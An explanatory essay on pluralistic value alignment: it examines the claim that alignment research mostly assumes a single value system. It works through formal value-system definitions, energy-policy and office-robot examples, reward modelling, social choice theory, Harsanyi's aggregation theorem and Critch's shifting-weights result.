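# Why value-alignment research has mostly assumed a single value system, and what that leaves open when stakeholders disagree

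## What a value system is and what it means to align an AI with one

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. People's values differ, so whoever aligns a system has to decide, openly or by default, whose values it should follow. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) states that "most literature on value-alignment has just considered a single value system." *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that most of the literature "has considered alignment to a single value system."

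Both papers go further in their introductions, describing a common assumption that an AI system *must* align with one value system, either an individual's or a society's. A researcher can study one value system because it is the simpler case, without believing that an AI should only ever follow one. A society's value system is also an odd sort of single system, since somebody has to derive it from the value systems of many people. How well the papers' claim holds up therefore depends on what counts as a value system, a term with a fairly exact meaning in this literature.

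### Values, priorities and interpretations

A value is a standard, such as security or fairness, that a person uses to judge actions or options as better or worse. The idea comes from social psychology. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as criteria that apply across situations, unlike norms and attitudes, which concern particular actions or objects. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) describes them the same way and gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends.

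Some researchers use the word "value" more loosely. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, uses it for whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life", and gives morning tea as one example. Alignment researchers usually say they mean moral values, but they don't hold to this strictly. For example, the 2024 paper includes cost-effectiveness as a value.

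Schwartz stresses that acting on one value often means giving up some of another. To know what a person would choose, one therefore needs both their values and their value priorities, meaning how much weight each value carries relative to the others. According to *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), researchers represent these priorities as complete rankings, comparisons of values two at a time, or numerical weights. A ranking gives only the order of the values, while a graded comparison also gives the strength of each preference. On the scale that Lera-Leri and colleagues use, 0.5 stands for indifference, and a grade of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development records a clear but not absolute preference for the environment.

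Two people can also share a value, and agree on how important it is, while disagreeing about how to act on it. A value interpretation is a person's judgement of how far an action or option promotes or demotes a value. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of respect at a funeral. They say that in Western cultures wearing black promotes respect and failing to do so demotes it, while Asian cultures may favour white. In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control.

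### The formal version

A value system consists of a set of values *V*, a set of options *A*, and one party's value interpretations and value priorities. Party *i*'s interpretations are numbers $J_i(v,a)$ between −1 and 1, one for each pair of a value and an option. The number is positive if the option promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. The party's priorities are grades $P_i(v,v')$ between 0 and 1, one for each pair of values.

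The details vary between papers. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues gave every action two judgements, one for doing it and one for not doing it. The 2024 version keeps only the judgement for doing it. In one of its two case studies, it also replaces the scale with a yes or no on whether a value is relevant to an option.

Options belong in the definition because priorities depend on context. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of someone who generally values freedom over safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A value system therefore describes how a person judges a particular set of choices, and the same person can have different value systems for different sets.

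The "party" need not be a person. In the European case study, each country has a value system, and the Netherlands prefers religiosity to permissiveness with a grade of 0.32, which is the share of Dutch respondents who called religion important in their lives. That grade might not describe any individual Dutch person's preference, so a "single value system" can already be a summary of people who disagree.

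Nothing in this definition says how judgements and priorities combine into a choice. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, supply a simple rule: multiply each judgement by the weight of its value and add up the results. They illustrate it with a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability; a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. Doubling the efficiency scores and adding gives −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and efficiency is the driver's most important value, because the gain in sustainability is large enough to make up for the lost time. (The result depends on the units of measurement, as the paper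 warns, so a weight of two means little until one knows what it multiplies.)

### Two residents and an energy policy

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents about future energy policy. The values they mentioned most included cost-effectiveness and the preservation of nature and landscape. Two invented residents, Femke and Douwe, are comparing a wind farm on a single site with solar panels on everyone's roof.

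Both agree about cost. The wind farm is good value (+0.8) and the panels are slightly expensive (−0.2). Landscape is harder, because there are two sensible ways to see it:

- Turbines spoil the horizon (−0.6), while panels leave it alone (+0.6).
- A single site spares the rest of the countryside (+0.4), while panels disfigure the old villages (−0.4).

A resident who puts cost first gives cost a weight of 0.75 and landscape a weight of 0.25, and one who puts landscape first does the reverse. If Femke puts cost first and thinks turbines spoil the horizon, the wind farm scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.45 for her. The other scores follow the same way.

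| What differs | Femke | Douwe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities only | Cost first; turbines spoil the horizon. Wind 0.45, roofs 0.00 | Landscape first; turbines spoil the horizon. Wind −0.25, roofs 0.40 | Femke picks wind, Douwe picks roofs |
| Interpretation only | Landscape first; a single site spares the countryside. Wind 0.50, roofs −0.35 | Landscape first; turbines spoil the horizon. Wind −0.25, roofs 0.40 | Femke picks wind, Douwe picks roofs |
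| Both | Cost first; turbines spoil the horizon. Wind 0.45, roofs 0.00 | Landscape first; a single site spares the countryside. Wind 0.50, roofs −0.35 | Both pick wind |

Femke and Douwe would cast opposing votes whether they differed in priorities or in interpretation, so their votes alone can't show which difference divides them. A survey that asked only which value matters most could hide the disagreement altogether. If they differed only in interpretation, both would answer "landscape" despite wanting opposite policies.

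Agreement can also mislead. When Femke and Douwe differ in both respects, they happen to want the same thing. But if turbine prices rose until wind also scored −0.2 on cost, Femke would switch to roofs (0.00 against −0.30), while Douwe would stay with wind (0.25 against −0.35).

Not every formal model lets parties differ in both their judgements and their priorities. The model in Lera-Leri and colleagues does. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way and differs only in the weights. They defend this as realistic in some settings, such as medicine, where the meaning of autonomy or beneficence is more or less settled. They concede that it fails elsewhere, since fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work.

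### What alignment means when there are several stakeholders

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides value alignment into a technical question, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to encode. He considers several things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, their interests, and values. An AI aligned with values does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". Both Lera-Leri papers adopt this definition. The definition doesn't require proof that values exist objectively because, as Gabriel points out, a system would in practice have to align with people's beliefs about value.

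In the energy example, an AI aligned with Femke's value system recommends the option that scores highest on her judgements and weights. An AI is always aligned with some particular value system, and when Femke and Douwe favour different options, no single recommendation aligns with both. Appealing to "human values" in general does not help much. If the phrase means the preferences that everyone shares, the set is effectively empty because people value conflicting things, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). Gabriel sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles for people who hold "reasonable and contrasting beliefs about value". Lera-Leri and colleagues call the task of aligning one system with a group of such people the pluralistic value alignment problem.

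The people in that group are the stakeholders: anyone whose interests an AI system's decisions affect, whether or not they use it and whether or not anyone asked them. Value sensitive design, the approach to building technology that Friedman and colleagues set out, has long separated direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect ones, who feel its effects without using it. (Usage varies. *Relative Principals* puts developers, companies and end users in a separate group of "shareholders".)

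The wide definition matters because the people who take part are often a small share of the people affected. In Paris's participatory budget, residents propose and vote on public spending. Abia and colleagues report that it had 137,622 participants in 2023, about 6.5% of the city's population. The other residents pay taxes towards the projects and live with the results.

Energy policy is one setting of this kind, and Lera-Leri and colleagues name two more, water governance and medical teams in which people with different ethical outlooks work alongside software agents. An AI assistant with many users is a newer one, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that AI agents often represent the interests of several parties at once. Unlike a municipality, which can build only one energy system for everybody, an assistant can give different users different answers, at least where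 an answer to one user does not affect anyone else.

### From behaviour to value systems

An AI developer has to work out the judgements and weights that make up a value system. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this value inference and split it into three steps: identify the relevant values, estimate each person's value system, and aggregate those systems. They infer values from both people's actions and the reasons people give for them. They argue that questionnaires that ask people directly about their values tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers.

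*Identification* turns this behaviour and text into a list of values that bear on the decision. In Súdwest-Fryslân, the designers of the consultation read residents' written reasons and kept the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. This method could easily miss a value that mattered a great deal to only a few residents. Policymakers had drawn up the six options separately, with a panel of 45 citizens.

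*Estimation* derives a person's value system from the list of values and that person's choices and reasons. Each Dutch participant divided 100 points among the six policy options and explained the division. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a method that uses a yes-or-no table of which values are relevant to which options for that person. A value's score is the total number of points given to the options it is relevant to. In their example, a participant gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four options and nothing to the rest. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four and scores 100, while landscape is relevant to three and scores 90. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80, and self-determination scores 70. If the participant's written reasons mention cooperation but not leadership, the method breaks the tie in favour of cooperation.

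The output rests on guesses about what the person had in mind, so it is less precise than it looks. The evidence for those guesses can conflict, because people's choices do not always match their stated reasons. AlgoSoc's *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems* (2025) describes this problem and proposes a system that addresses it by having AI agents interact with participants.

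*Aggregation* uses a rule to combine individual value systems into a consensus value system for the group. "Consensus" here means the output of a calculation and does not imply that anyone agreed to it. Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that the values and the options are the same for everybody, so their rule combines only the interpretations and the priorities. Aggregation can also produce more than one system; *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), for example, computes separate agreements for different groups.

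Separating the steps makes it possible to ask at which one a person's values were lost. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in a consultation on COVID-19 rules and whose estimated value system differs noticeably from the aggregated one. The list of values may omit something she cares about, or the estimate may rest on a misinterpretation of her behaviour. The problem may also be in the aggregation, for instance in a setting that favours the majority. Her software agent can question her further and correct the estimate, but her values may still differ widely from the consensus.

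## Where the literature assumes one value system, and how far the claim holds

Researchers use the phrase "a single value system" for at least four different things, so the claim that most alignment research considers only one is hard to check as it stands. Suppose that an AI is to advise Súdwest-Fryslân on the wind farm and the rooftop panels. Femke and Douwe agree that turbines spoil the horizon, but Femke puts cost first and Douwe puts landscape first. The AI's single value system could be:

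- one person's, such as Femke's. The AI recommends wind, and Douwe's priorities never enter the calculation.
- one that the developer assumes the whole municipality shares. The AI takes both residents' behaviour as evidence about the same priorities, and treats the difference between them as error.
- an average over many people. If cost and landscape each get a weight of 0.5, wind scores 0.10 and roofs 0.20, so the AI recommends roofs.
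- one that the developer writes. A developer who decides that cost should count for three quarters gets the same recommendation as Femke would, without having learned anything from her or from Douwe.

All of these look the same when written formally, with one set of judgements and one set of priorities, but residents can object to them on different grounds. Douwe can object to advice based on Femke's system because nobody consulted him. Femke can't make that objection to the average, but she can ask why she and Douwe should count equally, or why anyone should average at all.

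### One human in the founding definitions

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximise a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. A programmer normally writes this function. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to work out the reward function an actor is maximising by observing its behaviour over time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this only works if the actor behaves optimally, or close to it. It also assumes that a single reward function explains the behaviour, and in the basic case that function is one person's.

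Later research included more than one person. In a version by Natarajan and colleagues (2010), a robot watches several actors who cooperate to maximise a common reward, so there is still only one value system. Waugh and colleagues (2011) and Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) tried to infer payoffs from behaviour in games where the players' interests can conflict. Their methods can yield several reward functions but provide no way to choose which one a robot should serve.

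Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to define value alignment, and they saw two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning as the definition. A robot that copied a person's reward function would learn to want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should learn that the person wants coffee. A robot that only watches will also miss a lot, because someone making coffee efficiently has no reason to show it where the backup supplies are.

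"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The abstract refers to aligning a system with "the humans in its environment", but the formal definition has one human and one θ.

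One of their examples can be stretched to show what happens to a second person. A human and a robot make office supplies, and the reward for making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta)q.$$

The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose Femke (θ = 0.9) and Douwe (θ = 0.1) share the office and the robot mistakes them for one person. Femke makes two paperclips, which is the best choice only if θ is at least 0.5, and Douwe makes two staples, which is best only if θ is at most 0.5. The only value that fits both observations is 0.5, which describes someone who values paperclips and staples equally.

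The robot therefore makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to Femke and 50 to Douwe. A robot serving only one of them could have given that person 81. This is a decent compromise, but the robot has reached it by accident. If it couldn't make a mixed batch, it would rate 90 paperclips and 90 staples equally. It might well make the staples, worth 81 to Douwe and 9 to Femke, because it had concluded that neither of them would mind.

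Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast AI systems with employees, who have desires of their own. In AI, they argue, misalignment arises entirely because the robot lacks information that the human has, and anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. That is true only if there is one correct reward function. A robot that knew Femke's θ and Douwe's θ perfectly would still not know what to make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do suggest an extension in which the robot maximises the collective utility of a group of humans who may have competing objectives. But a follow-up, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), still models only one person and one robot, preparing a meal, although it defines value alignment as ensuring that robots optimise for "what people want".

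Some informal definitions also replace many people with one. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do." He says this is narrower than some other definitions because it covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not figuring out which thing is right.

Three years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described an aligned AI first as one that tries to do what "you" want and then as one that tries to do what "we" want. His example of failure was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. "You" and "we" are interchangeable in that example because almost everyone would prefer human flourishing to paperclips, but they aren't when Femke wants turbines and Douwe wants panels.

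Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, are the most open about the restriction. They ask how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions", and propose reward modelling. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from it what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on that model. They describe the setting as "aligning a single agent to a single user". They leave the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow, and how to trade off different users' preferences, outside the paper's scope "despite their obvious importance".

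They also claim that their approach is neutral between ethical outlooks, given enough feedback. The method can take feedback from anybody, but a reward model gives each output one score. A developer who pools feedback from users who disagree will therefore get some mixture of their value systems, even though the original definition concerned a single user.

### Values that a developer writes or takes to be shared

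Some researchers start from a moral theory or a set of rules instead of anyone's behaviour. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) calls this a "top-down" approach, in which a designer chooses the theory or rules and writes algorithms that implement them. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the classic illustration. The designer must either rely on personal moral beliefs, which may be mistaken, or look for principles that the public accepts, which are hard to find. According to Gabriel and Ghazavi, engineers have tended to prefer versions of utilitarianism because the theory seems to fit systems that learn by optimising. This apparent fit is a poor reason to impose a moral theory on people who reject it.

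The assumption that a society shares its values is harder to identify, because authors rarely state it. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue that much of the research implicitly assumes that "*the* controlling value exists and is discoverable." They study systems such as American criminal justice, where algorithms help people decide on detention, sentencing and parole. They object that most practical experience with ethical decisions counts against a universal controlling value for an application, and that stakeholders might not agree on such a value even if it existed. The second objection holds even if ethical questions have correct answers, because people can still dispute those answers, and the AI has to act while they do.

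### Counting humans and AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify cases by how many human stakeholders delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to. The number of humans always comes first. Applied to the Dutch residents, the classification looks like this:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
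| One human stakeholder | Single/single: Femke's assistant manages her heating | Single/multi: several assistants divide up the running of Femke's house |
| Several human stakeholders | Multi/single: one AI advises the whole municipality | Multi/multi: every resident has an assistant, and the assistants negotiate an energy plan |

A "single human stakeholder" in this scheme can be an institution, as long as it is internally aligned and organised enough for an AI to model it as one human. Critch and Krueger consider it an open research question when modelling an institution this way is appropriate. A sufficiently united municipal council would qualify, and Femke and Douwe would then no longer be counted separately in what would become a single/single case. The scheme classifies cases by the number of parties an AI answers to, and each party can contain any number of value systems.

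According to Critch and Krueger, much of the technical research cited in connection with catastrophic risks from AI has "focussed primarily on single/single delegation". They think this focus can mislead, because a powerful system is unlikely to keep a single stakeholder for long. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it.

They also compare their work with five earlier research agendas, which is the closest thing to a count in the safety literature of that time. Four do not directly address AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014; Amodei et al., 2016; Taylor et al., 2016; Leike et al.). The fifth, by Russell and colleagues (2015), partly does, in a section on law and ethics.

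Four out of five is a large share, but the five agendas are not a representative sample of the field. Critch and Krueger picked them because they overlapped in theme with their own agenda, and they wanted to show what it added. Krueger also co-wrote one of the four. Still, agendas influence what other people work on, so the omission probably mattered more than it would have in ordinary papers.

### Testing the word "most"

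Several groups of authors have described the field in much the same way:

- Gabriel and Ghazavi write that "most technical discussion of alignment" concerns one person and one agent. Elsewhere they describe a focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of "a single human operator".
- *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) says that most earlier work has a human either supervising a robot or demonstrating ideal behaviour to it.
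- Lera-Leri and colleagues make the broadest claim, about most of the literature on value alignment.

None of them backs the word "most" with a number.

For their systematic review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus for English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023. The search returned 734 papers. Screening these and following up their bibliographies gave them 172 papers, of which they analysed 85 in full.

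They report that "the majority of papers" looked only at alignment between two agents. They call this micro value alignment, a term from Liscio and colleagues, and contrast it with macro value alignment, which involves more than two agents and relies on mechanisms such as social norms. They found the lack of attempts to align several utility functions "particularly egregious", given how many alignment researchers use a utility function to encode values. But they give no figure for the majority, which could be as few as 43 papers if they meant the 85, or as few as 87 if they meant all 172.

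McKinlay and colleagues also find that when researchers discuss whose values a system should follow, they more often describe the combined values of a group, such as users or developers, than those of an individual. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the previous finding, because a researcher can model one human and one AI while letting the "human" stand for thousands of users. The model then treats those users as a single party, whose value system is either an average or one that the researcher assumes everybody shares.

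A useful count would therefore record, for every paper, not only how many human parties the model contains but also whose values each of them represents. No such count appears to exist, and making one would be laborious. McKinlay and colleagues found that definitions of value alignment were varied and often shallow, that some papers gave none, and that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

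Their selection of papers may also have tilted the result towards two-agent work. They excluded papers on AI governance, which probably contain a good deal about conflicting interests. They also point out that there is plenty of research on how groups of software agents form norms, and suggest that alignment researchers may overlook it because it isn't called value alignment. A search for "value alignment" will tend to miss it for the same reason.

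In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 200 publications about systems made up of AI agents. They sorted values into three levels: universal human values, the values of nations and industries, and the values of particular organisations. They then compared their survey with twelve others from 2023 to 2025, the years since language models took over the field. By their count, which covers surveys rather than individual studies, nine of the twelve address universal values. Two of those nine also address national or industry values, and none addresses organisational values.

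The comparison favours its authors' own work, as such tables usually do, and a survey of universal values may still discuss disagreement. Even so, it suggests that the typical "single value system" has changed. In 2016 or 2018 it belonged to one user, while in the surveys of language models it is more often a list of principles meant to hold for everyone. Zeng and colleagues leave out the values of individuals, and the higher levels in their scheme constrain the lower ones. The scheme recognises that nations and organisations differ, but it does not account for a resident who disagrees with the municipality.

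How far the claim holds also depends on what counts as the literature. Gabriel and Ghazavi restrict their claim to technical discussion, and Critch and Krueger theirs to technical safety research. Lera-Leri and colleagues set no such limit and include value sensitive design in their list of research on the value alignment problem. That approach dates from the early 1990s, and its methods include stakeholder analysis and citizen consultation, so part of the literature they cite had been dealing with many stakeholders for about three decades.

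Fairness research is also a counterexample, though a weaker one than value sensitive design. Osoba and colleagues treat it as part of value alignment, and many researchers study how algorithms treat different groups of people. But an auditor can check how a parole algorithm treats several groups using one definition of fairness, without asking whether the groups would define fairness differently.

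### Early proposals for many people's values

Some researchers worked on aligning AI with many people long before 2022. Gabriel and Ghazavi divide the proposals for general AI systems into two kinds. Some look for what idealised versions of people would agree on, and others use social choice theory to combine the views people actually have.

The best-known proposal based on convergence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should follow the wishes humanity would have if people were better informed, thought faster, had shared more of their upbringing and were closer to their own ideals. The idea has some appeal when people disagree because they are badly informed. Femke and Douwe might well settle their differences if they knew exactly how visible the turbines would be and what they would cost over thirty years.

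But if Femke cares more about money than Douwe does, better information may not bring them to agree. Gabriel and Ghazavi, following the philosopher John Rawls, doubt that evidence and reason alone could persuade everyone of a single moral theory. Yudkowsky's conditions also imagine people with a different upbringing. That makes agreement more likely, but it also gives the real Femke grounds to deny that the result is what *she* wants. And nobody can observe what people would want under these conditions, so the proposal describes a target but not how to find it.

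Social choice theory starts from people as they are. It borrows from welfare economics and the study of voting, where scholars have long examined how to turn information about individuals into collective judgements. Gabriel and Ghazavi name Baum (2017), who wrote on social choice ethics in AI, and Prasad (2018) as proponents of this approach. Leike and colleagues cite the same two authors on how to aggregate different users' preferences and trade them off, a question they set aside in their own work. Armstrong (2019) argued that systematically combining people's preferences about the world with their preferences about their own preferences could produce a utility function to guide an AI.

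Gabriel and Ghazavi think these proposals leave open whether preferences are the right thing to combine. Preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and technology shapes the choices people have. Gabriel and Ghazavi would rather have an AI follow principles that are widely endorsed by the people it affects. That would address the worry about bad preferences, but people would still have to agree on the principles.

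Other researchers brought the problem closer to actual decisions. Conitzer and colleagues (2017) wrote about moral decision-making frameworks for AI. Osoba and colleagues cite that work both as an attempt to build values into individual machines and as an example of sophisticated research on aggregating preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed a voting-based system for ethical decisions.

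The Moral Machine experiment, from the same year, gives an idea of the views voters would bring to such a system. It collected millions of people's intuitions about the trade-offs a self-driving car might face. Gabriel and Ghazavi call the outcome inconclusive. Some tendencies were clear, such as a preference for saving more lives over fewer, but the data were noisy and varied between cultures. People in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. A voting rule can count such a view accurately, but somebody still has to decide whether it should count.

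Critch and Russell (2017) studied stakeholders who hold different beliefs about the facts. According to Critch and Krueger, the paper derives the conditions a plan must meet to be Pareto optimal, as the stakeholders themselves see it, before anyone carries it out. A plan is Pareto optimal if no alternative would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. Many plans usually meet this standard, including some that heavily favour one side, so it rules out some plans but doesn't determine which to choose. In practice, Critch and Krueger add, stakeholders may also hide their disagreements for fear of upsetting each other, or because they expect others to exploit what they reveal.

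Stakeholders may also exaggerate their preferences. In the energy example, roofs score higher when everyone's true weights are averaged. If Femke claims to care only about cost, the average weight on cost rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Wind then scores 0.275 and roofs 0.10, so her lie gets the wind farm she wants chosen. Osoba and colleagues judged in 2020 that less research existed on getting people to state their preferences truthfully than on aggregating them, and far less on computational methods for managing compromise.

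The early proposals show that the field had considered disagreement, but most of them start with many people and still end with a single value system, in the form of one extrapolated volition, one utility function or one collective decision. Lera-Leri and colleagues do the same, since their method combines many value systems into one consensus. Their main objection is that other researchers take the final system as given and never ask how it was derived from the people it is meant to represent.

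### The claim in 2022 and in 2026

The claim was very probably right about technical work in 2022. Inverse reinforcement learning, the cooperative game and reward modelling all began with one human and one reward function. Authors who knew different parts of the field described the same concentration in separate works, perhaps independently. McKinlay and colleagues covered the right years and reported a majority, but gave no figure. The claim is much shakier when applied to everything that bears on aligning AI with values, because it leaves out value sensitive design and nearly two decades of proposals for combining people's views.

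The stronger statement by Lera-Leri and colleagues, that most researchers assume an AI *must* align with one value system, has little support, since the researchers discussed here were limiting the problem they worked on. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of different users but called it important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested studying groups with competing objectives. Christiano explicitly defined alignment narrowly.

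There is less evidence for 2026, because the papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed stop in November 2023 and the surveys that Zeng and colleagues compared stop in 2025. Since then, pluralistic alignment has become a named research area, and papers such as *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* start from several value systems. It is no longer fair to say that the literature has "just considered" one. Most papers may still do so, especially if we include every paper that trains a reward model on pooled ratings without mentioning whose values the raters hold, but whether most do is unknown.

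## Reasons for starting with one value system, and the replies

Researchers who work with a single value system rarely defend the choice at length. Leike and colleagues, for example, give it one paragraph. Six arguments could justify the practice, but researchers have stated only one in full, which is that engineers should work out how to align an AI and leave others to decide whose values it follows. They have stated some of the premises of the other five, and the remaining premises are reconstructed here from how they work.

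### Tractability

If an AI has one objective, a researcher who knows it can measure how far the AI falls short of the best option. With several people's objectives, somebody must decide how to trade them off before any option counts as best. Research moves faster when success is well defined, so it makes sense to begin with one objective.

This argument is mostly a reconstruction. Leike and colleagues praise games as benchmarks because progress in them is easy to measure, but their comparison is between games and real-world tasks and doesn't involve the number of users. Gabriel and Ghazavi attribute the field's focus on "one-to-one" cases partly to the size of the technical challenges.

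Starting with one person's values makes it possible to measure how far the office robot falls short. If it makes Femke a mixed batch worth 50 to her when it could have made 90 paperclips worth 81 to her in total, it falls short by 31. Douwe's values are the reverse of Femke's, so there is no such figure for the two of them together until somebody decides how much weight to give each person's values.

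Researchers can still measure a lot without deciding that. A batch of 40 paperclips and 40 staples is worse for both Femke and Douwe than 50 of each. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) lists several methods that search for a whole set of Pareto-optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for what a machine does after each possible series of observations. A researcher can test an algorithm by how close it comes to that set. But as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the set even includes a policy of serving one person and ignoring the other.

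The one-person case is also less clear-cut than the argument assumes, because, as Gabriel notes, a large set of reward functions usually fits the same behaviour. A researcher who has only watched Femke therefore doesn't know exactly which objective to measure the robot against. Even a robot that meets Femke's standard perfectly can be terrible for Douwe. Although tractability justifies studying a simplified problem, it doesn't justify using the solution on people whom the simplification left out.

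### Order of work

Nobody has yet solved the problem of learning one person's values, and a system that can't do that is unlikely to learn the values of a thousand people. Researchers should therefore solve the problem for one person before extending the solution to groups.

Researchers have often stated the second premise. Critch calls aligning an AI with a single human "already an interesting and difficult problem", and Critch and Russell say that inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version have only begun to address it. The problem remains open. In an online statement in September 2026, OpenAI was still promising to "seek technical solutions to alignment and monitoring". Gabriel and Ghazavi come close to the conclusion when they suggest that alignment with one person's instructions or intentions may be a stepping stone to alignment with a society. Critch and Russell accepted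 that the one-person problem was hard but still worked on aligning AI with several people.

The first premise is not strictly true. A municipality can learn from a vote that 60% of residents prefer rooftop panels without working out any resident's value system. But the argument's bigger weakness is its unstated assumption that a method for one person will carry over to many once somebody adds a way to combine their value systems. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which this assumption is right.

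Suppose that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose also that:

- the group's objective is an expected utility as well;
- everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes;
- whenever everyone considers one option at least as good as another, the group's objective ranks it at least as high (the Pareto condition).

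Harsanyi showed that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

The weights are fixed and none of them is negative. The theorem doesn't determine what they are.

In the office, θ (the value of a paperclip) is 0.9 for Femke and 0.1 for Douwe. If Femke's weight is *w* and Douwe's is 1 − *w*, the weighted sum of their rewards is the reward of a person with θ = 0.1 + 0.8*w*. Equal weights give θ = 0.5, and the robot makes 50 of each. A robot built to serve one person can therefore serve both unmodified, if somebody gives it the right θ.

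So the argument for starting with one value system holds up well under Harsanyi's conditions. The machine can treat a group as one more person without being rebuilt, but someone has to choose how much weight to give each member's utility. That choice is hard, because nothing in Femke's behaviour shows whether 81 units of her utility matter as much as 81 of Douwe's.

### Order of work when people expect different things

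People who disagree about energy policy often disagree about the facts too, such as what electricity will cost in ten years. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it requires shared beliefs. Critch worked out what happens without that condition.

In Critch's model, two people choose a policy for a machine before it starts work. Each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree. Critch proved that their policy is Pareto optimal, as they see it, only if the machine uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and shifts weight over time towards the person whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has observed.

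Suppose that Femke and Douwe start with weights of 0.5 each. Femke gave rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9, and Douwe gave it 0.1. If it rains, the machine multiplies each weight by the probability that its owner gave to rain, which yields 0.45 for Femke and 0.05 for Douwe. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

$$w_{\text{Femke}} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9, \qquad w_{\text{Douwe}} = 0.1$$

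If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but here the weights measure how much influence each person has over the machine's decisions.

Critch uses an example to explain why Douwe would agree to this. A robot divides a cake between Femke and Douwe, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They disagree about whether it will rain, but neither cares about the weather itself. (In the original example, the disagreement is about what colour the cake will appear to the robot.) If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Femke if it rains and to Douwe if it stays dry. Femke, who is 90% sure of rain, expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Douwe, who is 90% sure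 of a dry day, also expects 27, so both prefer this rule to an even split.

No fixed weights can produce this rule. If Femke's weight is *r*, the robot scores a whole cake for Femke at 30*r*, a split at 20, and a whole cake for Douwe at 30(1 − *r*). Femke can get the whole cake only if *r* is at least 2/3, and Douwe only if *r* is at most 1/3. Shifting weights can produce the rule. After rain, a whole cake for Femke scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for a split and 3 for a whole cake for Douwe. After a dry day, the two whole-cake scores swap.

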